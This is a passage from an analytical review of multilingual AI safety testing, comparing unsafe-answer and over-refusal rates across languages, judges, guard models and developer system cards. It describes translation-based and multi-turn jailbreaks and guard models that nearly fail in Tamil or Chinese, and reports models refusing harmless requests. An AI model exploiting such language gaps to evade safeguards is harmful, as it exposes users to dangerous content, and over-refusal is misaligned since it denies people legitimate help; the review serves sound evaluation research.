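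Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the fitted model could predict results in a language withheld from fitting. It ranked a random safe response above a random unsafe one 87.5% of the time, but a version without τ did exactly as well. The language-specific part of the analysis therefore added nothing to these predictions, which relied on estimates of which AI models are safe and which prompts are hard. None of the simpler methods they tested used a prompt's average result in other languages, which would have been the natural comparison.

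The study also relies mainly on one dataset of English prompts. A language model rated 45 of the 315 prompts as mostly harmless, so answering them is hardly a failure. Zhang and colleagues tested only models they class as closed, many of them smaller, cheaper versions. The term τ includes whatever the other terms don't explain, such as mistranslation and some of the judge's error, so a high value identifies a prompt worth inspecting but doesn't show why the value is high.

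### Incomprehension that counts as safety

A model that can't understand a request will often produce something harmless, and a simple scoring rule counts this as safe. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) gives a clear example. Aya 101, a multilingual open model, had an unsafe-response rate 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, but its comprehension rate in Yoruba was only 0.28. In contrast, GPT-4o mini's unsafe-response rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba.

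Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok's failure to understand other languages could explain why it looked safer outside English. They used a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, to separate genuine responses from those that showed Grok had not understood the language. These failures made up 2.2% of responses across Javanese, Swahili and Bengali, and were most common in Javanese, at 4%. Removing them changed each language's rate by less than one point, and English remained 6 to 10 points less safe than the other three.

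This rules out obvious incomprehension as the explanation for Grok's results. The audit would have missed subtler cases because it counted every refusal as genuine, even when the model had only half understood the request. It also covered only one family of commercial models, and smaller models can be far worse.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, studied models that can fetch web pages. They audited non-harmful answers from four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters that had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Of these answers, 40.0% were genuine refusals. Another 51.5% were language failures, in which the model declined because it struggled with the language or gave a generic, mistaken or incoherent answer. Chinese and Hindi both have plenty of web text, so the problem isn't limited to languages with little of it.

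The choice of models can change a study's conclusion. Among requests for which the small models had fetched a page, their average share of harmful answers fell from 64.3% to 52.7% when users wrote in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole instead of English. For four commercial models, it rose from 46.5% to 60.7%. Someone who saw only the small models' results might conclude that safeguards work better in these languages than in English.

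Nawal and colleagues also used a measure that needs no judge: whether the model fetched the web page that came with a harmful request, which the system records in any language. The average share of harmful requests that led to a fetch rose from 46.9% in English to 67.4% in the other languages, and it rose for all ten models. To check whether models were fetching more pages of every kind, the team also sent harmless requests. The commercial models fetched pages for about 95% of these in both English and Igbo, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, so they were worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests in Igbo. However, fetching a page isn't harmful in itself, and this measure works only for models that have tools for fetching pages.

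Harmless prompts are useful in ordinary tests for the same reason. One of the models that Al Sahili and colleagues tested refused harmful prompts about equally often in all the languages studied, so it offered roughly the same protection in each. But it was much less useful outside English, where it refused between 13.0% and 23.7% of harmless prompts, compared with 6.4% in English.

### How reliable are judges outside English?

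Nearly all large multilingual tests use an LLM judge, because hiring people to read a million answers in ten languages would be too expensive. The judge may itself perform poorly in some of these languages.

Nawal and colleagues had one native speaker per language score 400 answers on the same five-point scale as their judge, GPT-4o. The speaker's and judge's scores matched exactly for 85% of answers in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. But weighted kappa, which takes into account how far apart the scores are, was almost the same in all three (0.72, 0.75 and 0.73), so the judge wasn't clearly worse in Hindi.

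They had no native speakers for the languages with less web text, so they machine-translated the answers into English and had them labelled again. The new labels matched the old ones for between 72.4% and 94.7% of answers. When they added a second translation system for Igbo and Swahili, all three labels agreed for 60.3% to 85.5% of answers. This check shows that the labels are unstable, but not which label is right. The judge may have misread the Igbo answer, or the translation may have removed the harmful detail.

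In the study by Zhang and colleagues, two people's verdicts of safe or unsafe matched GPT-5.2's for 93% and 97% of 300 responses. The results for individual languages are less certain because each had only 30 responses. Average kappa was 0.96 in English, 0.73 in both Bengali and Chinese, and 1.00 in Swahili. But the people who checked the Swahili responses read them through Google Translate, so the score is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 can judge Swahili responses accurately.

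Three judges from different companies scored 9,450 responses. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.66 in Javanese to 0.80 in Korean, and was 0.78 in English. Switching the judge from GPT-5.2 to Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised the measured unsafe-response rate of one GPT-4o mini configuration from 6.6% to 9.7%. That shift is as large as many reported differences between languages, so studies that use different judges can't be compared directly.

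Judges seem to recognise refusals more reliably than harmful answers, possibly because a refusal usually has a recognisable form, while the harm in an answer may depend on one technical detail. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared two judges with people on 185 responses from a test in English, Chinese and Spanish. Both judges agreed with people more often about whether a model had refused than about whether it had complied in an unsafe way. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the two outcomes separately.

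They also found that limiting the length of answers can introduce error. With a limit of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments in which models write), one model's answers were cut off 10% of the time, and more often for some language combinations than for others. A judge that sees only the start of an answer may miss the harmful part. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens nearly eliminated the cut-offs.

The effect of a judge's errors on the gap can be calculated. The measured rate of harmful answers is the share of all answers that are harmful and caught by the judge, plus the share that are harmless but wrongly flagged. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are truly harmful in both English and Igbo. If the judge catches 95% of harmful answers in English and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the measured rate in English is 10.4%.

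- If the judge catches only 70% of harmful answers in Igbo, the measured rate there is 7.9%, and Igbo looks safer than English.
- If it catches 95% but wrongly flags 8% of harmless answers, the measured rate in Igbo is 16.7%, and Igbo looks much less safe.

A judge can also distort the measured gap even when its error rates are the same in both languages. For example, if 10% of answers are harmful in one language and 30% in the other, and the judge catches 70% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones in both, the measured rates are 11.5% and 24.5%. The measured gap is therefore 13 percentage points instead of 20.

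These calculations are a reason for caution about the small Llama test. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* checked its translations by keeping only prompts on which two translation systems roughly agreed, which changed the rates by at most 2.4 points. It acknowledges that it had no equivalent check on the guard model that labelled the answers. If the guard model wrongly flagged one in eleven harmless answers outside English and none in English, that error alone would produce the whole gap.

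### Counting only prompts that are safe in English

Some researchers look only at prompts that a model answered safely in English and measure how many get an unsafe answer in another language. This excludes prompts that the model handles badly in every language. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026), the broadest study of this kind, tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The models' average rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

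Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) appears to describe the same test. The company, which sells multilingual evaluations, took prompts from existing datasets, translated them with commercial software, and had an automatic grader label more than 210,000 responses. That works out to roughly 270 prompts per language. People checked samples of both the translations and the labels.

A conditional rate of this kind differs from the safety gap. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 prompts unsafely in English and 25 in Igbo, including eight that it answers unsafely in both. The safety gap is 15 percentage points. The conditional rate is 18.9%, because the model answers 17 of the 90 prompts that were safe in English unsafely in Igbo. This rate excludes the two prompts that it answers unsafely in English but safely in Igbo.

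A conditional rate ignores prompts that get an unsafe answer in English but a safe one in the other language, so it can never be negative, and inconsistency alone can make it large. A model that gave unsafe answers to a random 20% of prompts in every language would have no safety gap, but its conditional rate would be 20%. Running the English prompts twice provides a control, which is the share of safe answers that become unsafe in the second run. Only the excess over that share reflects the change of language.

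Conditioning also makes models harder to compare, since each is scored on a different set of prompts. Suppose model A answers 90 prompts safely in English, and 27 of them (30%) become unsafe in Swahili. Model B answers only 60 safely in English, and 15 of them (25%) become unsafe. B looks better, but it is scored mostly on easy prompts. On the 55 prompts that both answered safely in English, A might fail on 11 (20%) in Swahili and B on 14 (25%), which makes A look better. In practice, Migone found that nine of the ten models changed rank across three ways of conditioning, all meant to estimate the same quantity from the same responses.

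Nawal and colleagues had a related problem. They could score an answer only if the model fetched the page, and the language of a request affected whether it did. They therefore repeated the comparison using only the requests for which each model had fetched the page in English. The share of harmful answers from the commercial models still rose, from 45.2% to between 66.0% and 83.9% depending on the language, so a different mix of requests is unlikely to explain the increase.

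In Migone's results, the highest rates were concentrated in certain language families, largely the same ones for all ten models, which suggests that safeguards are generally weaker in those families. But the pattern is confounded with degenerate translation, meaning translations too garbled to work as text. All the models received the same translations, so a bad one could shift all ten results together, and the shift could be mistaken for a property of the language.

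The models also differed in which languages they had the most trouble with, and Migone found that these differences remained after every control. Translation is less likely to explain them, because every model received the same text. But models may differ in how they respond to garbled text, which isn't quite the same as differing in safety.

Filtering out bad translations can reduce the distortion they cause and show how large it is. When Nawal and colleagues kept only the Igbo requests that passed their strictest check, the increase in fetches for harmful requests fell from 27.5 to 23.3 points, so poor translation explained only a small part of it. But filters make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to remove prompts that had lost their original intent, and it rejected 24 English copyright prompts that nobody had changed. Only 190 of the 300 harmful requests they sampled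 reached the final analysis, and none of the 45 about copyright did.

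## Are models less safe in the languages that are tested less?

Models are often less safe in languages with little safety research, but the gap has shrunk since 2023 and now depends heavily on the model. Leading commercial chatbots show little or no gap in most recent tests, while some open models and several guard models still show a large one.

### How the gap has changed since 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79% of harmful prompts in low-resource languages and under 15% in high-resource ones. They counted a prompt as successful if it drew a harmful answer in any language in the group, so the rate for a single language was lower. Using MultiJail, Deng and colleagues (2023) found that prompts in low-resource languages drew harmful output about three times as often as those in high-resource languages.

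Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, found that simply translating prompts no longer works well to jailbreak commercial chatbots, but longer conversations still produce harmful answers. However, the models they tested date from about 2024.

The closest comparison with 2023 comes from *ROK-FORTRESS*, in which Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran MultiJail on 13 models and collected 81,900 answers. The unsafe-response rate was 24.5% in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), about 1.1 times the 22.2% rate in the high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). The models differ from those tested in 2023, so this doesn't show how much any one model improved.

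Most of the remaining gap came from three models. Mistral Large 3 was less safe in the low-resource group by 8.8 percentage points, EXAONE 3.5 7.8B by 9.4 points, and Llama 3.1 8B by 17.4 points. The gaps for the other ten ranged from −1.5 to 2.8 points and averaged slightly below zero. Lee and colleagues describe all 13 models as releases from 2025 or 2026, but EXAONE 3.5 and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, so Mistral Large 3 is the only recent model with a large gap. They also write that every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was within one point, but their figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8 points.

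They report that the overall difference of 2.3 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.24). That p-value is roughly what the test would give if it counted each of the 2,205 prompts in the seven languages once. If it treated all of the roughly 57,000 answers in those languages as independent, the same difference would be highly significant. Neither calculation is quite right, because the answers all come from 315 requests put to the same 13 models. The size of the gap is more informative than the p-value.

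*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which includes newer models, scores safety from 0 to 1 on 2,680 prompts in four languages, 670 of them in English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 both in English and overall. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower overall than in English, though three scored slightly higher overall.

The overall score includes English, which makes the difference look smaller than it is. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, so it averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages. The perfect scores are also hard to interpret, because a test that a model passes completely can't reveal a difference between languages, though harder prompts might.

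Prompt design can also make English look worse. In their main test, on national security and public safety, Lee and colleagues found that 14 models gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English, by 10.2 points on a 100-point severity scale (95% interval 9.3 to 11.1). With plain requests instead of adversarial ones, the difference was small for closed models and reversed for open ones. Some of the apparent safety in Korean therefore came from adversarial prompts that worked less well after translation. The Korean answers were also about half as long as the English ones, which left less room for harmful detail.

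### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

Few studies have people score the answers. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* had two native speakers of each language score answers from six older models. It used 400 prompts in each language, 228 of them newly written about Nigerian situations. The published rates come from a sample of 2,160 answers, 120 for each model in each language.

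| Model | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in Nigerian Pidgin | Unsafe in Yoruba | Yoruba prompts understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 48% | 25% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 46% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 23% | 41% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 12% | 6% | 92% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 28% | 1% | 8% |

With 120 answers, a rate can be off by up to about 9 points. The rise for GPT-4o mini is well beyond that, with 95% intervals of 12% to 26% in English and 33% to 50% in Yoruba. Its refusals fell from 47% of prompts to 1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly everything in all three languages and was no less safe in the Nigerian ones, so a gap is not inevitable.

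The six models' average unsafe-response rate was 26% in English, 31% in Pidgin and 19% in Yoruba. Yoruba appears safest because four of the models understood fewer than a third of the prompts. Pidgin has even less language technology than Yoruba, but most models understood it far better because it shares much of its vocabulary with English. Three of them were 12 to 15 points less safe in Pidgin than in English. Models may be most dangerous in languages they understand well enough to answer but not well enough to recognise harm.

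The comprehension scores are flawed because the annotators apparently treated a refusal as a sign of understanding for Gemini but not for GPT-4o mini. In English, GPT-4o mini refused 47% of prompts and received a comprehension rate of 50%, while Gemini refused 69% and received 98%. The inconsistency affects the Yoruba scores less, because five of the six models almost never refused in Yoruba.

### One small model, several answers

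Llama 3.1 8B appears in several of these studies, and its measured gap varies widely. In the small test from *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, its unsafe-response rate was 0% in English (95% interval: 0% to about 5%) and 9.3% in the other five languages combined. In those five languages, the model gave unsafe answers to 24 of 125 requests with background text (19.2%) and 11 of 250 without it (4.4%). Longer prompts offer more opportunities for translation errors, so this difference doesn't necessarily reflect the model's safeguards.

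The paper compares its 9.3% with the 79% reported for GPT-4 in 2023 and suggests that two years of safety training explain the drop. But the two figures describe different models, and the older figure combines results from several languages. The rerun of MultiJail is better evidence of a change over time.

The scoring rule matters even more. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports that, after plain translation of the prompts, three small open models failed more often in lower-resource languages. Llama's failure rate rose from about 8% in the top tier to nearly 80% in the bottom tier. But the paper counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a failure, and by that rule Llama failed on 100% of prompts in Yoruba. The native speakers in the Nigerian study also found that Llama never refused in Yoruba, but they judged only 11% of its answers harmful. Many of the others repeated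 the prompt or made no sense.

### Twelve languages of South Asia

For IndicSafe, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's team wrote 500 prompts in English, which native speakers translated into 12 Indic languages. The team then collected 60,000 answers from ten models. GPT-4o, the judge, labelled 18.7% of the answers as unsafe, 18.4% as refusals and 12.4% as ambiguous. These rates cover only the Indic languages, so they allow comparisons among those languages but not with English.

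Safety varied more between models than between languages. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 1.0% for Grok-3 to 49.5% for Qwen1.5 7B. Within a single model, the share of answers labelled safe had a standard deviation of 4 to 14 points across languages. Models gave relatively many safe answers in Hindi and Marathi, and more often refused or answered ambiguously in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi.

The unsafe shares aren't comparable with the rates in other studies. Only 330 of the 500 prompts belong to harmful categories, while 125 are harmless and 45 are deliberately tricky. Under the judge's instructions, factually wrong answers also counted as unsafe. The judge labelled just 4.6% of Qwen1.5's answers "safe", although a quarter of the prompts were harmless. The model's weak command of the languages probably explains much of this result.

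In IndicSafe, a model's answers to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. This is a strict criterion, since a model that received its usual label 84% of the time in each language, independently of the others, would meet it for only about 12% of prompts (0.84^12 ≈ 0.12). Errors by the judge, GPT-4o, also add to the inconsistency. Its agreement with bilingual annotators (kappa) was 0.64 overall, and ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi.

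Small differences between languages are also uncertain. With 500 prompts, a rate of 20% for one model in one language has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

### Eight open models in up to 60 languages

*How I Aligned Your Model* reports the widest recent test of open models, using 200 requests from HarmBench in 60 languages and 500 from another collection, WildGuardMix, in 44. The table compares results for the original English requests with the average for the translated versions. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that each model refused in the HarmBench part of the test.

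| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 31.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
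| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 14.2% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 4.6% |

Olmo has the clearest gap. It gave no unsafe responses to the 200 English prompts in HarmBench, which could be partly chance but would be unlikely if its true rate were above about 2%. Gemma appears less safe outside English on one collection and safer on the other. Where it appears safer, its English rate of 6.5% has a 95% interval of 3.8% to 10.8%, which includes the 4.2% rate for the translations, so the difference may be noise.

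Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS gave almost no unsafe answers in any language, so open models don't necessarily have a safety gap between languages. A model can also give few unsafe answers without refusing everything. Qwen3.5 refused few harmless HarmBench-style requests, though it refused more of the harmless requests based on WildGuardMix (17.0%).

An LLM judge scored all these answers. Two judges from another model family also scored a sample of 5,000, and the main results went in the same direction.

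### Speech

*Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that accept audio. Its benchmark, RedVox, uses recordings of real people and covers English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The models gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of requests in English and 10.0% in the other four languages, all of which have plenty of web text.

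The gap came mostly from open models. Voxtral's rate was 28% in Spanish and French, about 15 points higher than in English. No proprietary model exceeded 3.1% across all languages. GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest rate, 1.1%, but in another 9.9% of cases it gave a harmless answer only because it had misunderstood the request.

RedVox provides less evidence about spoken requests than its name suggests, because only about a quarter of its 3,414 released entries contain harmful speech. In the rest, the harmful request is written and the audio is silence or background noise. The requests also differ somewhat between languages, because Savoldi and colleagues prepared twice as many in English and only half of the participants agreed to release their recordings. A statistical model that accounted for such differences supported the main results.

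### Guard models

Guard models can fail in a language even when the chatbot they guard is safe in it. Researchers usually score guard models by F1, which combines the share of flagged messages that are harmful with the share of harmful messages that are flagged, and has a maximum of 100%.

Chua and colleagues tested 13 guard models on RabakBench, the Singaporean benchmark. Mustafa and Wu report that one of them, WildGuard, scored 78.89% in Singlish but 2.32% in Tamil. Unless nearly all the Tamil messages it flagged were harmless, it caught only about one harmful message in 85. A service that relied on WildGuard would have almost no protection in Tamil beyond the chatbot's own refusals.

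A guard model can also fail in a language with abundant data. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 66.50% in Singlish but only 0.06% in Chinese. Chinese is in the highest resource class and is the most common language in safety datasets after English, so a shortage of text or published research can't explain the low score. A more likely explanation is what the developer built the filter to handle.

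Models show similar failures in African languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Abdullahi et al.) reports that one model's F1 score fell from 36.94% in English to 1.41% in African languages. Models with broader training did better than those built specifically for safety. A specialised filter's performance may drop more when the language changes because it has learned to recognise harm from a narrower range of text.

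### Over-refusal, the opposite error

Mustafa and Wu found that only five of 27 safety benchmarks measure over-refusal systematically, and one of those covers only English.

On the LinguaSafe benchmark, Claude was less likely to give unsafe answers in Arabic and Thai than in English, but more likely to treat harmless prompts as dangerous. This suggests that Claude was more cautious in Arabic and Thai, but not necessarily better at recognising harm.

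Other models more often make both errors, refusing harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers. In IndicSafe, Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi (77 out of 125), yet 45.5% of its answers across all languages and prompts were unsafe. Making such a model more cautious would not fix it, because it can't reliably distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Only 5.3% of Llama 4's answers across the 12 languages were unsafe, but it refused 23.2% of harmless prompts in Telugu.

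Over-refusal doesn't closely follow how much data a language has either. Qwen1.5 refused 33.6% of harmless prompts in Hindi, one of the best-resourced languages in the set, compared with 26.4% in Malayalam and 21.6% in Bengali.

Filters placed in front of a model can block more harmless queries than the model itself does. The filter in the CSRT paper rejected nearly all harmless mixed-language queries and 87.1% of harmless queries in Bengali. RTP-LX found a smaller but still serious problem when it used models to detect toxic text, with Gemma 2B labelling up to 40% of harmless passages as toxic.

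The published rates may overstate over-refusal. When safety experts reviewed prompts from *How I Aligned Your Model*, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some of the refusals counted as errors were probably reasonable.

### Does neglect predict failure?

Several tests show that models are less safe in lower-resource languages. Besides the 2023 results, Mustafa and Wu cite S-Eval, where safety scores fell from 55.85% in Chinese to 46.15% in Swahili. But the studies above mostly group languages by how much web text they have, and none relates a language's unsafe-response rate to its number of safety papers or datasets.

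The effect of limited safety testing is hard to separate from the effect of limited web text. Chinese has a large amount of web text and many safety datasets, while Javanese has little of either. Tests also tend to be worse in neglected languages, so differences in the measured rate of unsafe responses may partly reflect the quality of translation and judging.

Comparing a few languages can't establish whether models are less safe in the languages that are tested less. Suppose the correlation between scarcity and unsafe answers were 0.6 across ten languages, the number in MultiJail. The 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the data would be compatible with no relationship. Adding prompts or models wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the small number of languages. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether the unsafe answers were caused by a lack of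 web text, a lack of safety research or something else.

In most of the recent evidence, safety varies more between models than between languages. In RedVox, the share of unsafe responses was roughly twice as high in the other languages as in English, but it was 20 times as high for the worst model (21.9%) as for the best (1.1%). In the MultiJail rerun, the same change of languages made Llama 3.1 8B much less safe but barely affected GPT-5.2. Some models are least safe in English. A language's resource class can't explain these differences between models, because it is the same for every model.

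Test quality matters too. A competition in detecting hate speech covered English, Bengali, Assamese and Bodo, a language spoken mainly in north-east India. Bodo had the fewest resources of the four, but the best system scored higher in Bodo (an F1 of 0.85) than in English (0.81). The Bodo examples were the easiest on average, and annotators agreed about them far more often (kappa of 0.633, compared with 0.366 in English). Careful data may have made up for some of the scarcity, or an easy test may have hidden it, so the result doesn't show that filters protect Bodo speakers better than English speakers.

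Any ranking of languages by resources also misses differences within a language. Azmi and colleagues found that models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers considerably more often in everyday Indonesian. Both varieties have the same resource class and count as the same language in a survey of papers.

RedVox is more useful for separating the effects of scarce safety data from those of scarce data in general. French and German have abundant web text and many text-based safety datasets, but very little safety data for speech. Savoldi and colleagues suggest that this shortage probably explains the gap. If so, neglect in safety research can matter even where general data is plentiful. But most of the gap came from open models, so how much safety work each developer did may matter more than how much research was published.

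The strongest evidence on cause comes from changing the training data. *How I Aligned Your Model* trained four families of small models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones in 44 languages, then tested them on HarmBench requests in up to 60 languages.

| Model | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Harmless requests refused before | Harmless requests refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
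| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 19.8% |

The unsafe-response rate fell in all four, although Olmo began to refuse many more harmless requests. Llama also lost some general ability, with its score on a test of school mathematics falling from 84.0% to 68.5%.

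These results support the idea that a lack of safety training causes some of the failures outside English. They give less support to the idea that each language needs its own safety data, because the improvement was almost as large in languages left out of the training. Some of the improvement might have come from extra safety training, regardless of language. A language with no published safety research can therefore still benefit from a developer's safety training in other languages, and the number of papers about it is a poor guide to how safely a particular model will answer in it.

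## What do AI developers and official testers report for each language?

Most leading models work in many languages, but few developers have reported safety work in more than one. In 2025, Yong and colleagues looked at the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Developers had published system reports, which describe a model and its tests, for 24 of them. Of these 24 models, 20 had wide multilingual support, but the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming for only five.

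This count covers only what developers reported, and the others may have done such work without describing it. Yong and colleagues credit OpenAI, Meta and Cohere with concerted efforts but call these limited in scope. Because the count is yes-or-no, it also omits which languages a developer tested, how hard the tests were and what the results were. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes enough detail to answer some of these questions for its own models, but one company can't represent the whole industry.

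### What Anthropic tests, and in which languages

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. In September it published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Both cards report a safety test in the same seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi (new in February), Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian.

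| Test | Model | Languages | How Anthropic reports the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful and harmless requests | Opus 4.6 | 7 | For each language |
| Harder versions of these requests | Opus 4.6 | English only | One figure |
| Single harmful and harmless requests | Fable 5.1 | 7 | One figure for all languages |
| Single requests about child safety or self-harm | Fable 5.1 | "All tested languages" | One figure for all languages |
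| Longer conversations with a simulated user | Fable 5.1 | Not stated | One figure for each type of harm |
| General knowledge (Global-MMLU) | Fable 5.1 | 42 | Average |
| Knowledge of Indian culture and other subjects (MILU) | Fable 5.1 | 11 | Average |
| General knowledge (Global-MMLU) | Fable 5.2; Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 | 15 of the 42 | For each language |

All seven languages in the safety test belong to the two best-resourced of Joshi and colleagues' six classes, so the test provides no direct evidence about any low-resource language.

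### Seven languages, four models

The February card gives the share of harmful requests that received a harmless response in each language. The unsafe-response rates in the table below are 100% minus these figures. The table also lists Opus 4.6's over-refusal rate.

| Language | Opus 4.6, unsafe | Opus 4.5, unsafe | Sonnet 4.5, unsafe | Haiku 4.5, unsafe | Opus 4.6, harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
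| English | 0.89% | 0.52% | 1.40% | 1.00% | 0.37% |
| Arabic | 0.13% | 0.18% | 1.81% | 1.21% | 1.09% |
| Chinese | 0.36% | 0.34% | 2.66% | 1.61% | 0.56% |
| French | 0.28% | 0.18% | 1.54% | 1.00% | 0.54% |
| Korean | 0.28% | 0.36% | 2.91% | 1.64% | 0.82% |
| Russian | 0.39% | 0.41% | 1.96% | 1.05% | 0.35% |
| Hindi | 0.22% | 0.17% | 2.08% | 1.61% | 1.06% |

Anthropic describes the differences between languages as minimal for both Opus models, which is true in absolute terms. But Opus 4.6 gave an unsafe answer about seven times as often in English as in Arabic. Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, gave twice as many unsafe answers in Korean as in English. Results from independent tests were similarly mixed.

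Anthropic does not report margins of error for individual languages. Its margin for Opus 4.6 across all seven languages is 0.05 percentage points. If that is a 95% interval, there were roughly 8,000 answers per language, and the margin for the English rate is about 0.2 points. The higher rate in English is therefore probably not noise, though repeated answers to the same prompts would make the true margin somewhat wider.

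Opus 4.6 was safest in Arabic, but it also refused harmless requests most often in that language. Anthropic suggests that the model balances caution slightly differently in some languages. That explanation fits Arabic and Hindi better than Russian. In Russian, Opus 4.6 gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers as in English without refusing more harmless requests.

Anthropic acknowledges in the card that these tests are nearly too easy to be useful. The standard test has about 6,000 handwritten prompts. To find remaining weaknesses, Anthropic generated 140,000 harder ones, but ran them only in English. Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.04% of harmless English requests in the standard test and 8.50% in the harder one, where the requests came with elaborate explanations of why the user was asking. It may also refuse more of these harder requests in Hindi or Korean, where its rates in the standard test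 were similarly low (0.13% and 0.08%).

### One figure for seven languages

In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests. This figure isn't comparable with the February rates because Anthropic has since changed the test. Fable 5.1 scored lower than Opus 5, and Anthropic attributes much of the gap to answers about illegal drugs in which Fable 5.1 refused the explicit request but then added related practical detail. The graders were deliberately strict about such answers.

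The sections on harmful requests give no breakdown by language. A pooled rate of 5.33% could mean about 5% in every language or, if the languages carry equal weight, 3.4% in six of them and 17% in the seventh. Opus 4.6's pooled rate was 0.36%, which left much less room for hidden differences.

Yong and colleagues use results from XSafety to show that an average can hide a low score in one language. Vicuna, an early open model, averaged 69.3 out of 100 for harmlessness across ten languages but scored only 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2), but its lowest score in any language was worse (62.6 against 70.1). Yong and colleagues recommend that developers report the worst score along with the average.

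Pooling results across languages also hides whether a safeguard helps speakers of every language. On the claude.ai website, where Fable 5.1 follows standing instructions from Anthropic, its unsafe-response rate fell to 0.47%. Most languages must have seen most of the improvement for the pooled rate to fall that low, but a rate of 3% in one language and almost zero in the rest would produce nearly the same figure.

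The largest failures occurred in longer conversations, and the card doesn't state which languages the simulated users wrote in. Without the standing instructions, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout 60% of conversations about suicide and self-harm (margin of error 14 points), compared with 99.30% of single requests. The two tests use different scoring rules, so the difference partly reflects stricter grading. Results by language would still be most useful for longer conversations, since Marx and Dunaiski found these more effective than translated single prompts.

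Anthropic (2026) also publishes shorter summaries in its Transparency Hub. The summaries for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, released in September and October, describe tests of political even-handedness, honesty, election integrity and the misuse of agents without naming a language for any of them. The political test uses 1,350 pairs of requests, and the summary's example contrasts Democratic and Republican views of healthcare. Readers have to consult the full system cards for more detail.

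### What a missing result means

A missing result doesn't mean that a developer didn't test a language. Anthropic's September card gives only one rate for a test the company ran in seven languages, though the company must have been able to calculate a rate for each. Developers may also test a language through contractors, or keep results private because they reveal weaknesses that attackers could use. The 19 models outside Yong and colleagues' count of five could have had any amount of unreported safety work.

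An unpublished test is of little use to anyone outside the company that ran it. A hospital in Lagos that wants to use Claude in Yoruba can't tell whether Anthropic has tested Claude's safety in that language, or what any tests found. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for developers who build products on Claude, advises them to test "any languages relevant to your specific use cases". But these customers may not have a safety benchmark in the language or people to score the answers.

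Anthropic's published results also have a gap, because it ran the September tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, such as classifiers that monitor conversations in real time. Users may therefore be safer than the rates suggest. But classifiers can perform much worse in one language than another, as WildGuard did in Tamil, and the model's own rates don't measure this difference.

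### Capability scores reach further than safety scores

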